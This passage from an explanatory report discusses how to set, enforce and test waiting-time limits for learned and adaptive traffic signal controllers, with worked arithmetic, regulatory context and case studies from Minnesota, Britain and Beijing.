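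3. It rescales the policy's remaining probabilities. If the policy gave 0.90 to the through traffic, 0.08 to the left turns and 0.02 to the side road, the new values are about 0.98, 0 and 0.02.
4. It picks a phase with these probabilities and repeats the check one second later.

| Seconds since the driver stopped | Keep the main road green | Change to left turns | Change to the side road |
|---|---|---|---|
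| 0 to 70 | open | open | open |
| 71 to 84 | open | blocked | open |
| 85 | blocked | blocked | open |

The controller must switch by second 85, which is the limit minus the yellow and all-red times. At that point the side road is the only option left, so its probability becomes 1 even if the policy had given it a probability near 0. If the controller decided only every ten seconds, it would have to switch at second 80.

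The deadline for starting a change is earlier when drivers are waiting on two side roads. Suppose a second side road has its own phase, and a driver stopped there at second 0 too. The signal cannot serve both at second 90, so it has to start changing to one of them by second 70. The light there then turns green at 75 and stays green until 85, which leaves five seconds to change to the other. The program must therefore check a whole schedule, because checking each driver separately would reveal no problem until second 85, when only one of them could still get a green light by second 90.

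Some limits on red time are impossible to meet. Suppose four phases all have traffic waiting, each minimum green is 10 seconds, and each change takes 5 seconds. The shortest possible red for any one phase is then three minimum greens and four changes, or 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 = 50 seconds, so no controller could keep to a limit of 45 seconds.

### What the limit guarantees

Training with a multiplier can leave the side road waiting 90 seconds in most rounds while its average wait stays at 60. A fixed limit prevents this whatever the neural network has learned, and the arithmetic above is enough to prove it. The limit also holds on the first day of operation and in traffic that the simulator never produced.

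The guarantee depends on the rule's assumptions, though. If the rule starts counting when a sensor detects a car, a broken sensor keeps the count from starting. A rule that gives every approach green at fixed intervals avoids this problem but wastes green time on empty roads. An ambulance with absolute priority can also delay the next change past the deadline.

The limit also applies to each red light, not to a driver's total wait. Suppose twenty cars reach the side road just as its light turns red, and each green lasts only the minimum of ten seconds. Five cars leave per green, so the twentieth leaves on the fourth green. With a maximum red of 90 seconds, that driver can wait 398 seconds without the controller breaking the rule. To protect drivers at the back of a queue, the designer also has to require a green long enough to clear the queue, which may be impossible in oversaturation.

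A learned policy is likely to exploit this gap. If its reward is throughput and the main road is saturated, it maximizes that reward by keeping the side road on red for as long as permitted and then giving it only the minimum green, so the longest permitted red becomes the usual one.

### What it costs when traffic is uneven

Suppose the main road is saturated and a car is always waiting on the side road. If the maximum red is R seconds, each signal change takes five seconds and the side road gets ten seconds of green, the main road has green for R − 10 seconds out of every R + 10. The table shows how many vehicles an hour the main road can then serve, assuming a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour.

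| Maximum red on the side road | Main road's share of the time | Main-road vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 50% | 900 |
| 60 s | 71% | 1,286 |
| 90 s | 80% | 1,440 |
| 120 s | 85% | 1,523 |
| 240 s | 92% | 1,656 |

If 1,500 vehicles an hour arrive on the main road, a 120-second limit leaves just enough capacity. With a 90-second limit, the queue grows by 60 vehicles an hour, even if each side-road green lets only one car through. The same limit would add almost no delay at night.

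A fixed limit also can't adjust to the traffic at a given moment. If the signal has to change at second 85 but a group of cars on the main road will have passed by second 95, it would make sense to wait ten more seconds, but the limit doesn't allow it. A controller trained under an average limit could wait and compensate later.

Training the policy with the rule in place can avoid much of this waste. The policy can then learn to serve the side road in a gap at second 60 instead of letting the deadline interrupt a dense stream at second 85. A designer can also combine a trained limit on the mean wait with a looser fixed limit that seldom takes effect.

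### FairSCOSCA: fairness without learning

Most cities with adaptive signals have no learned policy to restrict. SCOOT and SCATS, which Riehl and colleagues imitated for their baseline, together control more than 60,000 intersections. FairSCOSCA adds fairness to this kind of system through two changes to its timing rules.

The baseline adjusts the signals in three ways. After each cycle, it compares how fully traffic used the green on each road and moves green time towards the phase with the highest use, up to a maximum. Every fifth cycle, it lengthens the cycle if the busiest lane used more than 92.5 percent of its green and shortens it if that lane used less than 87.5 percent, keeping the cycle length between a minimum and a maximum. It also shifts the start of the cycle at neighbouring intersections so that cars meet a series of green lights.

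This design already offers some protection, because a road that gets a lot of green tends to use a smaller share of it, and the system then stops giving that road more. Max-pressure has no such correction, and Riehl and colleagues found that it neglected side roads more.

The first change in FairSCOSCA is the formula that weighs the busiest phase's needs against the waiting time on the stopped roads. The second ends a green early for a car on another road that has just missed its own green. Suppose the threshold is 30 seconds of remaining green and the adjustment is ten seconds. If a car on the side road arrives early in the main road's green, with 45 seconds left, the threshold is exceeded, so the signal cuts the main road's green by ten seconds and adds them to the side road's.

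In the next cycle the main road gets its ten seconds back, and the rule allows no further early ending at that intersection. A driver who just misses the green in that cycle therefore faces a longer red than usual. The rule moves waiting from one cycle to another without limiting how long a driver can wait.

The table shows averages over 20 simulated runs of an afternoon peak in Esslingen.

| Controller | Vehicles served | Average delay | Longest delay |
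|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 7,462 | 325 s | 2,677 s |
| Max-pressure | 10,438 | 145 s | 1,247 s |
| SCOOT/SCATS baseline | 12,135 | 127 s | 878 s |
| With waiting time in the formula | 12,470 | 114 s | 852 s |
| With early ending of greens | 12,191 | 129 s | 808 s |

Adding waiting time to the formula raised throughput by nearly 3 percent and average speed by 6 percent. Riehl and colleagues suggest that the signal divides green time better because it has more information. The case for ending greens early is weaker, because their breakdown by road gives longest delays of more than 1,020 seconds for drivers from both main and side roads, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 808 seconds.

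A fixed rule can prevent endless red lights and still cause long delays. The fixed cycle gives every approach a green in each cycle, but it had by far the longest delays. It served so few vehicles that queues built up, and drivers had to wait through repeated red lights at up to five intersections.

Riehl and colleagues also used a computer to choose FairSCOSCA's settings, including the formula's balance between efficiency and waiting time, solely to minimize average delay. The settings that determine how much waiting on a side road counts were therefore chosen to suit traffic as a whole.

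### Minnesota's four-minute limit

The US state of Minnesota limits waiting times at its ramp meters, the signals that release cars gradually from motorway entry ramps. Ramp meters involve much the same trade-off as the car on the side road, because people on the ramp wait so that the larger stream keeps moving. According to *Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, metering also helps people on long trips more than people on short ones.

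In the autumn of 2000, Minnesota turned off the ramp meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for eight weeks to see what they achieved. According to the state transport department's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, motorways carried 9 percent less traffic without the meters, travel times rose by 22 percent and crashes rose by 26 percent. Speeds fell by 7 percent, which on its own would lengthen a journey by less than 8 percent, so the speed and travel time figures probably don't cover the same trips.

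Most people surveyed thought traffic had become worse. They had seen that metering worked but still thought the waits were too long. Support for changing the meters rose from 60 to 70 percent, and the changes people wanted included faster release, shorter hours and fewer meters.

In 2002, MnDOT introduced a system that measures waits automatically and adjusts the ramp meters to limit them to four minutes on local ramps and two on ramps between motorways. Queues must also not reach the surrounding streets. According to a research summary by MnDOT (2009), Minnesota law sets the four-minute maximum. The summary adds that inaccurate metering algorithms can cause long queues and waits, so here too the limit depends on good measurement. Star Tribune's *Early adopter*, an article for the meters' fiftieth anniversary, still gives four minutes as the maximum.

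The limit may have slowed traffic somewhat. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) found that speeds on four test corridors were 5 to 10 percent lower in 2001 than in 2000. Less strict metering could explain part of the drop if the state had already introduced it by then, but so could growth in traffic. Over the same period, the share of commuters who wanted to abolish the meters fell from 21 percent to about 14 percent, according to the department.

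### Who should choose the number

Minnesota divided the work sensibly. Consultants measured the meters' effects, a technical committee and a citizens' committee oversaw the study, and surveys and focus groups reached 1,540 road users. MnDOT also asked drivers how long they waited and how long they were willing to wait. The result was a legally binding numerical limit that the department's engineers had to meet.

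A city could divide the decision about a learned signal in a similar way. Engineers can work out which limits are feasible and how each would affect traffic, as in the table of maximum reds. Lowering the limit from 120 seconds to 90 would shorten the longest red on the side road by 30 seconds, but 83 fewer vehicles an hour could pass on the main road. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether that is worthwhile. An elected council has that authority, and residents can vote it out. A regional or national road authority is better placed to set an outer limit that applies everywhere, so that a council cannot favour its own residents over people passing through.

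The vendor is the worst choice to set these limits, although it will often set them by default when it ships a product with preset values. Buyers tend to compare average travel times, which a vendor can improve by letting a few people wait. The exact workings of SCOOT and SCATS are also trade secrets, and Riehl and colleagues think this secrecy has discouraged practical changes to make such systems fairer.

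This question is about to arise in Australia, where the City of Moreton Bay in Queensland planned a trial for later in 2026. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) describes the trial and argues that cities should settle their public goals before they choose the technology. Mirjalili imagines an intersection near a school at 8:30 am, with a line of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children waiting to cross. Mirjalili also cites a 25 percent cut in travel time and a 40 percent cut in waiting from a pilot in Pittsburgh. Besides these figures, a council that wanted to set a limit would need to know the longest waits, how often people cross on red, and how both change under several possible limits.

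A sceptic might object that a limit hides a value judgement just as a weight does. Setting the limit at 90 seconds instead of 120 gives up main-road capacity for side-road drivers, and that choice implies an exchange rate like Levinson's break-even weight for Sydney. The number may also look more scientific than it is, because the traffic data don't show that a four-minute wait on a ramp is acceptable and a five-minute wait is not.

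This is true, but a limit is much easier to read and contest than a reward weight. A driver with a watch can check whether a red light lasted more than 90 seconds and complain to the council if it did, but nobody at the roadside can check whether a squared waiting term had a weight of 0.02. Residents can also see who is missing from a list of limits. If drivers have a maximum wait and pedestrians have none, residents can ask why.

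The advantage shrinks if the city publishes only the number. Residents also need to know when the count starts, whether the limit applies to the red light or to a person's whole wait, what happens when a sensor fails, and how often the signal has exceeded the limit. Even a limit that is easy to understand would protect nobody if it were too loose to ever take effect.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. For these traffic systems, the requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then generally have to comply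 only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which would include most city signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

It is less clear whether a learned signal controller counts as a safety component. The amended law excludes AI that serves only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient, which is how many designers would describe their controllers. But it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A designer could argue that separate hardware prevents conflicting greens, so a bad policy would cause only delay.

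The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that such signals would be included, since they list AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as an example of a high-risk system. The draft dates from May, before the final amendment. It does not treat software that analyses traffic flow without changing the signals as high-risk. It also says that regulators should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, which helps the designer's argument. A signal is high-risk only if a member state has formally identified the road authority or traffic-system operator that runs it as critical, so identical signals in two cities could have different legal status.

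Fairness has almost no bearing on this classification. The European Commission's draft excludes components that only prevent non-physical harm, such as infringements of rights, and a five-minute wait at a red light does not count as physical harm. One of the draft's examples is a traffic control system that can give some road users priority over others. The draft describes this as an advantage because it improves traffic flow, and classifies the system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause accidents or delay ambulances.

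If a traffic signal is high-risk for safety reasons, the European Union requires its provider to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. These rules might cover a crossing where long waits lead people to walk on red, or sensors that regularly miss wheelchair users. A driver who waits a long time only because few others use the same road would probably have no claim under them.

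## Testing a controller for fairness

Before a learned controller takes over a real intersection, the city needs evidence that it will keep to the limits. Most of this evidence has to come from simulation, where a bad policy delays nobody. A sound test goes in this order:

1. Write down the groups, the measures and the limits before training starts. Anyone who picks the measure afterwards can usually find one on which the new controller wins.
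2. Prepare light, dense and oversaturated traffic, traffic that is very uneven between the roads, and traffic that comes in bursts.
3. Train the controller several times from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Run each version on many simulated hours.
4. Run tuned max-pressure and tuned actuated control on exactly the same arrivals.
5. For each group, report the mean wait of the slowest 5 percent. Also report how much average delay the fairness requirement added.

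Each kind of traffic can reveal a different fault in the controller. Light traffic shows whether the signal holds a lone car for no reason, and uneven traffic shows whether it keeps the quieter road waiting too long. Bursts of traffic show how quickly it recovers. Oversaturation, when more traffic arrives than the junction can handle, shows who waits longest.

For training, Yan and colleagues randomly chose the total demand at the start and end of each 20-minute run, and how much of it went to each of the 12 lanes. This produces many different traffic patterns with little effort. But random shares rarely leave a whole road with only a few cars, so a designer has to add that case deliberately.

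### Cars that never get through

Simulators often calculate average travel time only from vehicles that got through, so a signal can improve its score by never giving one road a green light. Suppose 1,400 cars an hour use the main road and one car a minute arrives on the side road. Signal A keeps the main road green for the whole hour, while signal B gives the side road a green light every two minutes. Signal A can score better because its average excludes the 60 side-road cars that never got through.

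| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road cars through, and their average time | 1,400 in 15 s | 1,400 in 22 s |
| Side-road cars through, and their average time | none | 60 in 65 s |
| Average time of the cars that got through | 15 s | 23.8 s |
| Share of all cars that got through | 95.9% | 100% |
| Average time, counting stuck cars up to the end of the hour | 88.4 s | 23.8 s |

A is better by almost nine seconds on the usual measure, which leaves out the 60 stuck cars. Those cars have been there for half an hour on average, and including them reverses the ranking.

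Yan and colleagues dealt with this by tracking the cars that had not yet passed the light. For each one, they subtracted its entry time from the length of the run. The average of these times always fell as the policy improved, whereas the average travel time could rise or fall. In the final test, they also reported the share of vehicles that got through.

Both remedies require a breakdown by road. In the lightest traffic that Yan and colleagues tested, every controller left 2 to 3 percent of cars unserved because some cars arrived just before the test ended. Beside that result, Signal A's overall figure of 95.9 percent served would not look alarming. A breakdown would reveal the problem by showing that the signal served 100 percent of cars on the main road and 0 percent on the side road.

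The average wait for stuck cars can also be misleading without the number of cars. If ten cars have waited 60 seconds and one has waited 30 minutes, the average is 218 seconds. If the signal then releases the ten, the average rises to 1,800 seconds.

A cleaner method is to keep adding traffic after the measured hour and follow that hour's cars until they leave. If some are still there an hour later, the tester records their waits so far as minimums. The results should include cars that the simulator is holding outside a full road, because they are waiting too.

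### One bad cycle in a good hour

Suppose 200 drivers use a side road in an hour. 190 of them wait 30 seconds each, and the other ten arrive during one very long red and wait 240 seconds each. The average wait is 40.5 seconds, which looks fine. The 95th percentile is 30 seconds, because exactly 95 percent of drivers wait no longer than that. The better number to report is the mean wait of the slowest 5 percent, which is 240 seconds.

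The tester also has to calculate the measure separately for each group. If those 200 drivers are pooled with 1,400 from the main road, the slowest 5 percent contains 80 people, of whom at most ten waited at the long red.

Tests often leave out pedestrians. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most thorough recent test suites for learned signals, but it covers only vehicles. Most simulations even assume that all cars have the same size and unobstructed speed, according to Fang and Sadeh's report for the US Department of Transportation, *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*. Leaving out pedestrians also makes the limits for drivers look easier to meet, because a 15-second crossing phase in every two-minute cycle would take up an eighth of the time.

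### A strong competitor and enough runs

The measured improvement from a controller depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that almost all earlier studies used very simplified signal plans as baselines. It compares its own controller with the actuated plans in use on the real corridor.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* also sets a high standard by using the full eight-phase layout of US signals and comparing against an optimised actuated controller. The reinforcement-learning controller cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement. Reporting delay by movement helps in judging fairness because it shows that no movement's average delay rose to reduce another's.

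The traffic used in a test can put one of the methods being compared at a disadvantage. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, Webster's method often did worse than equal green times. They explain that demand changed too quickly for a plan based on recent traffic, which seldom happens on real roads.

All the controllers being compared should operate under the same fixed limits, such as a maximum red time. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of learning with the effect of the limits. To measure how much fairness reduces efficiency, the designer also needs to test the same controller trained without the waiting limits.

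Results vary with the random seed for training and with the simulated traffic. The charts by Yan and colleagues show only a fifth of the standard deviation between training runs, so the curves look steadier than the results were. Al Rafi and colleagues used one seed and reported the five best checkpoints of each run. A city installs a single policy, so it should choose that policy on one set of traffic and test it on another.

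Estimating the longest waits precisely takes many simulation runs. In the Esslingen simulation, the longest delay had a standard deviation of 323 seconds between runs. With 20 runs, the standard error of its average is 72 seconds, and reducing that to 20 seconds would take about 260 runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller breaches a limit in fewer than one hour in twenty, a tester needs 59 simulated hours in a row without a breach.

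### When no controller could meet the limits

Suppose a main road crosses a side road, and pedestrians have their own phase of 15 seconds. Each cycle also has three 5-second phase changes. The busiest lane on the main road receives 900 cars an hour and the busiest lane on the side road receives 720. Each lane can release 1,800 cars an hour during green. The city wants every queue to clear on each green and no pedestrian to wait more than two minutes.

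To clear its queue, the main road needs green for half of the cycle (900/1,800) and the side road for 40 percent of it.

| Cycle length | Main road | Side road | Crossing | Changes | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 45 s | 36 s | 15 s | 15 s | 111 s |
| 120 s | 60 s | 48 s | 15 s | 15 s | 138 s |
| 300 s | 150 s | 120 s | 15 s | 15 s | 300 s |

The greens fit only if the cycle lasts at least five minutes, and then a pedestrian can wait more than four and a half minutes. At this demand, a controller can meet either limit but not both. If the side road also received 900 cars an hour, the two roads would together need the whole cycle, and no cycle length would work.

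In a simulation with a 120-second cycle, the queues left when the greens end grow by nine cars every cycle. In training with a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier keeps rising or stays at its cap. A badly trained policy can produce the same signs, so the designer should do this arithmetic before attributing them to poor training.

### Limits met in name only

The record of red times can look perfect even when greens are too short to clear the queue and drivers wait through several reds. A tester can find this fault by counting the drivers who wait through a second red.

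Queues that extend beyond the detector are harder to notice. Wire loops in the road cover at most about 35 metres and cameras about 60, according to handbooks cited by Al Rafi and colleagues. A waiting car takes up roughly 7 metres, so a loop covers at most about five cars.

In the earlier example of a twenty-car queue that loses five cars on each green, the last driver waits 398 seconds under a 90-second maximum red. The detector doesn't reach that driver until the third green, so the signal records a wait of only about 100 seconds. In simulation, a tester can detect this undercount by comparing the recorded waits with the true ones. On the street, a detector whose far end is always occupied is a warning sign of the same problem.

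### Limits that fail under new traffic

A policy can also meet its limits in training and break them when demand changes. A tester can check for this by raising and lowering demand by a fixed percentage, such as 15 percent, but the same increase is a harder test at a busier intersection. With 15 percent more traffic, an intersection at 70 percent of its capacity rises to about 80 percent, while one at 90 percent becomes oversaturated. It is therefore better to define the test traffic as a share of capacity.

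Test results should report breaches separately for each kind of traffic. Suppose a controller runs for 60 hours in each of five kinds of traffic and breaks its limit in 12 hours, all of them with bursts. It has then broken the limit in 4 percent of all hours but in 20 percent of the hours with bursts. The overall figure would pass a test that allows breaches in 5 percent of hours.

### What to do when limits conflict

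Whoever sets the limits should also rank them, so that the controller relaxes the least important first. Minimum greens, crossing times and the all-red interval protect people from collisions, so the controller should never relax them. The longest wait for pedestrians and the longest red for each road could come next. Clearing the queues could come last, because keeping a maximum wait takes a known amount of time per cycle, whereas an oversaturated road can still have a queue however much green it gets.

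In the example with a 120-second cycle, the pedestrian crossing and signal changes leave 90 seconds of green for two roads that need 108. Cutting both greens by the same proportion gives the main road 50 seconds and the side road 40. On the main road, 25 of every 30 arriving cars get through each cycle, and on the side road, 20 of every 24. After half an hour, the queues are 75 and 60 cars long, and the last driver in either will wait six minutes. Sharing the shortage equally does not reduce throughput, because the intersection serves 45 cars per cycle however the 90 seconds are split.

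The rule for relaxing a limit should depend on how much traffic is arriving, not on queue length, because a learned policy can influence the queue. If a long queue on the side road suspended that road's limit, a policy rewarded for throughput could increase its reward by letting the queue grow. The controller should also log every time it relaxes a limit, so that the city can see whether exceptions have become routine.

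### From one simulator to another

A controller that passes in simulation may still fail on the street. Fang and Sadeh name four obstacles: unreliable detectors, slow or failed communication between intersections, compliance with signal standards, and the variety of road users.

Al Rafi and colleagues measured some of these effects by training signals in one simulator and moving them to a second that represented real streets. With nothing else changed, average travel time differed by at most 19 seconds between the two. Then, in 33 settings on ten road networks from the US, Germany and China, they changed what the signal could detect, how it carried out its choices, how vehicles drove, or which goal counted.

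Every kind of change made the controllers perform worse, and some added hundreds of seconds or more to average travel time. The most harmful change was a delay before a chosen phase took effect, as happens where a countdown has to finish first. Performance generally fell most in congested networks.

Such a delay would also undermine a fixed limit. With a 90-second maximum red, a 20-second countdown means the controller must decide to change the light by second 65 instead of second 85. If the designer assumes 20 seconds and the real countdown takes 60, the light turns green at second 130.

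Al Rafi and colleagues compared 18 remedies. Those that estimated what had changed, for example by predicting the traffic at the end of the countdown, tended to work best. Training under the same delay without such a prediction helped far less. For faulty detectors, changed driving and changed goals, no remedy worked everywhere, and some made the controller perform worse than it did with no remedy.

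Broken detectors caused the smallest typical loss among the sensing problems, but that result is less reassuring for fairness. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported nothing. They therefore simulated a broken detector as one that always reads zero, so that its lane looks empty. If few drivers use that lane, they may wait a long time while average travel time barely changes.

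In one setting, the hidden goal gave most weight to fairness, defined as the spread in throughput between approaches. Controllers trained on their ordinary reward did worse on this goal than controllers trained on it directly, so a designer can't count on efficient control to produce fairness. However, unless the definition adjusts for demand, it treats a busy road and a quiet road as unequal even when nobody waits on either.

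Other researchers try to make training more realistic. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Müller, Rangras and colleagues combined a realistic traffic model with a unit that enforces regulations and safety rules. In *Fully-Autonomous, Vision-based Traffic Signal Control*, Garg, Chli and Vogiatzis trained a camera-based signal on randomised simulations so that real streets would differ less from its training.

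### Salford and Cambridge

In early 2020, the British sensor company VivaCity was running a signal in Greater Manchester that had been trained by reinforcement learning, and by September it controlled three neighbouring junctions in Salford, according to Traffic Technology Today. Fang and Sadeh, however, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed such a signal.

Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* reports early results in which average journey times on "key routes" were 30 percent lower while the system was in control. That figure excludes the other routes, where delays would be longer if the signals favoured main roads.

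At a single junction, VivaCity (2022) reported an average of 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys, compared with 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the previous system. The sample is large and the average fell by 23 percent, but both averages cover the whole junction and don't show the results for each approach road.

A later pilot in Cambridge used a stronger baseline, newly recalibrated MOVA, a British system that adjusts signals using detectors. The organisers also chose their measures early. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) lists average waits for pedestrians and cyclists, bus journey times, and journey times and flows for general traffic.

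VivaCity reports that the learned signal shortened local journey times by only 1 percent compared with this competitor. When it gave priority to pedestrians, their waiting time fell by 30 percent. Connecting Cambridgeshire also reports that motor traffic performed about equally under the two systems and that the benefits for walking and cycling were significant. The drop from 23 percent to 1 percent isn't directly comparable because the junctions differ, but it is consistent with the suspicion that comparing against untuned competitors inflates results.

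The Cambridge trial is the most useful of these for judging fairness because its results separate pedestrians from drivers, but the published figures don't include the slowest 5 percent of either group. An outside evaluator compared the system with MOVA, but the key findings VivaCity listed from that evaluation are all about how well its sensors work.

### Beijing in 2026

Beijing has deployed AI-controlled signals on a larger scale. The table gives the main results from three 2026 Beijing Daily reports: *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* on Haidian district, *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* on Chaoyang district, and *车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* on a system from the navigation company Amap.

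| System | Reported | Intersections | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidian | June | 19 | At 13 of them, speeds up about 21% and congestion index down about 19% |
| Chaoyang | August | 62 | Average delay at main intersections down more than 15%; stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Amap, in several districts | November | nearly 100 | Average stopped time down 19.4% |

None of the reports describes its system as reinforcement learning. In Haidian, a large AI model produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. Amap's system recommends timings to the traffic police.

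The results are all averages or totals, and they don't include the longest waits or separate figures for side roads or pedestrians. On Chaoyang Road, an off-peak round trip past 58 signals used to involve 18 or 19 stops and now involves 7 or 8. Drivers along the road clearly benefit, but coordinating greens on a main road can take time from the streets that cross it. A system that gave those streets far too little green time would score just as well.

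At one intersection, Amap's system added a phase for traffic from the south alone. Average stopped time there fell by 28.9 percent and the flow rose by 11 percent. A regular driver told Beijing Daily that getting through at rush hour used to take two or three red lights and now usually takes one. Counting the red lights each driver waits through on every approach would show whether the change left drivers from other directions worse off.

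Amap relies on data from people using its navigation app, so it detects traffic better where more people use the app. Roads with fewer users could therefore get too little green time, as with other connected-vehicle data. The Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) calls for a plan that lets people take over the Chaoyang signals and quickly restore conventional control if sensors or networks fail.

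### An acceptance test for one intersection

The following test is for a main road that crosses a side road, with a 15-second pedestrian phase and 5 seconds lost at each change. With a 120-second cycle, the busiest lanes of the two roads can carry a combined 1,350 cars an hour. The numbers are illustrative, and a city would replace them with its own.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fixed limits | No road has a red longer than 120 s, and no pedestrian waits more than 120 s for the walk signal. |
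| Traffic, in cars per hour in the busiest lane of the main road and side road | Light: 300 and 100. Dense: 700 and 450. Uneven: 1,050 and 100. Bursts: 700 and 200, with the side road rising to 500 for ten minutes. Oversaturated: 900 and 720. Always 100 pedestrians an hour, some of them in groups. |
| Runs | Train five times. Run each version for 60 hours in each kind of traffic, none of it used in training. |
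| Competitors | Max-pressure and actuated control, both tuned and under the same fixed limits, and the same learned controller without the trained waiting limits. All face identical arrivals. |
| Slowest 5 percent | Mean wait of at most 150 s for drivers on each road and 115 s for pedestrians, except in oversaturation. |
| Single waits | No driver waits more than 300 s in any of the 60 hours, except in oversaturation. |
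| Cars left over | Every car from the measured hour leaves within the next hour, except in oversaturation. |
| Average delay | No higher than under the better of max-pressure and actuated control, and at most 10% higher than without the trained waiting limits. |
| Oversaturation | The fixed limits still hold. The shares of arriving cars served on the two roads differ by at most 5 percentage points. |
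| Faults | Test a side-road detector that reads zero, a detection range of 20 m, a dead pedestrian button, and phase changes that come 20 s late. The fixed limits hold, or the signal switches to a fixed-time plan within two cycles. |
| Street trial | For four weeks, the new controller only logs its choices. For the next twelve, it alternates weekly with the retuned existing signal. Observers time pedestrians and the ends of long queues on sample days, and count people who cross on red separately. |
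| Publication | The city publishes the slowest 5 percent for each group, the average delay, every breach, and every time the controller relaxed a limit. |
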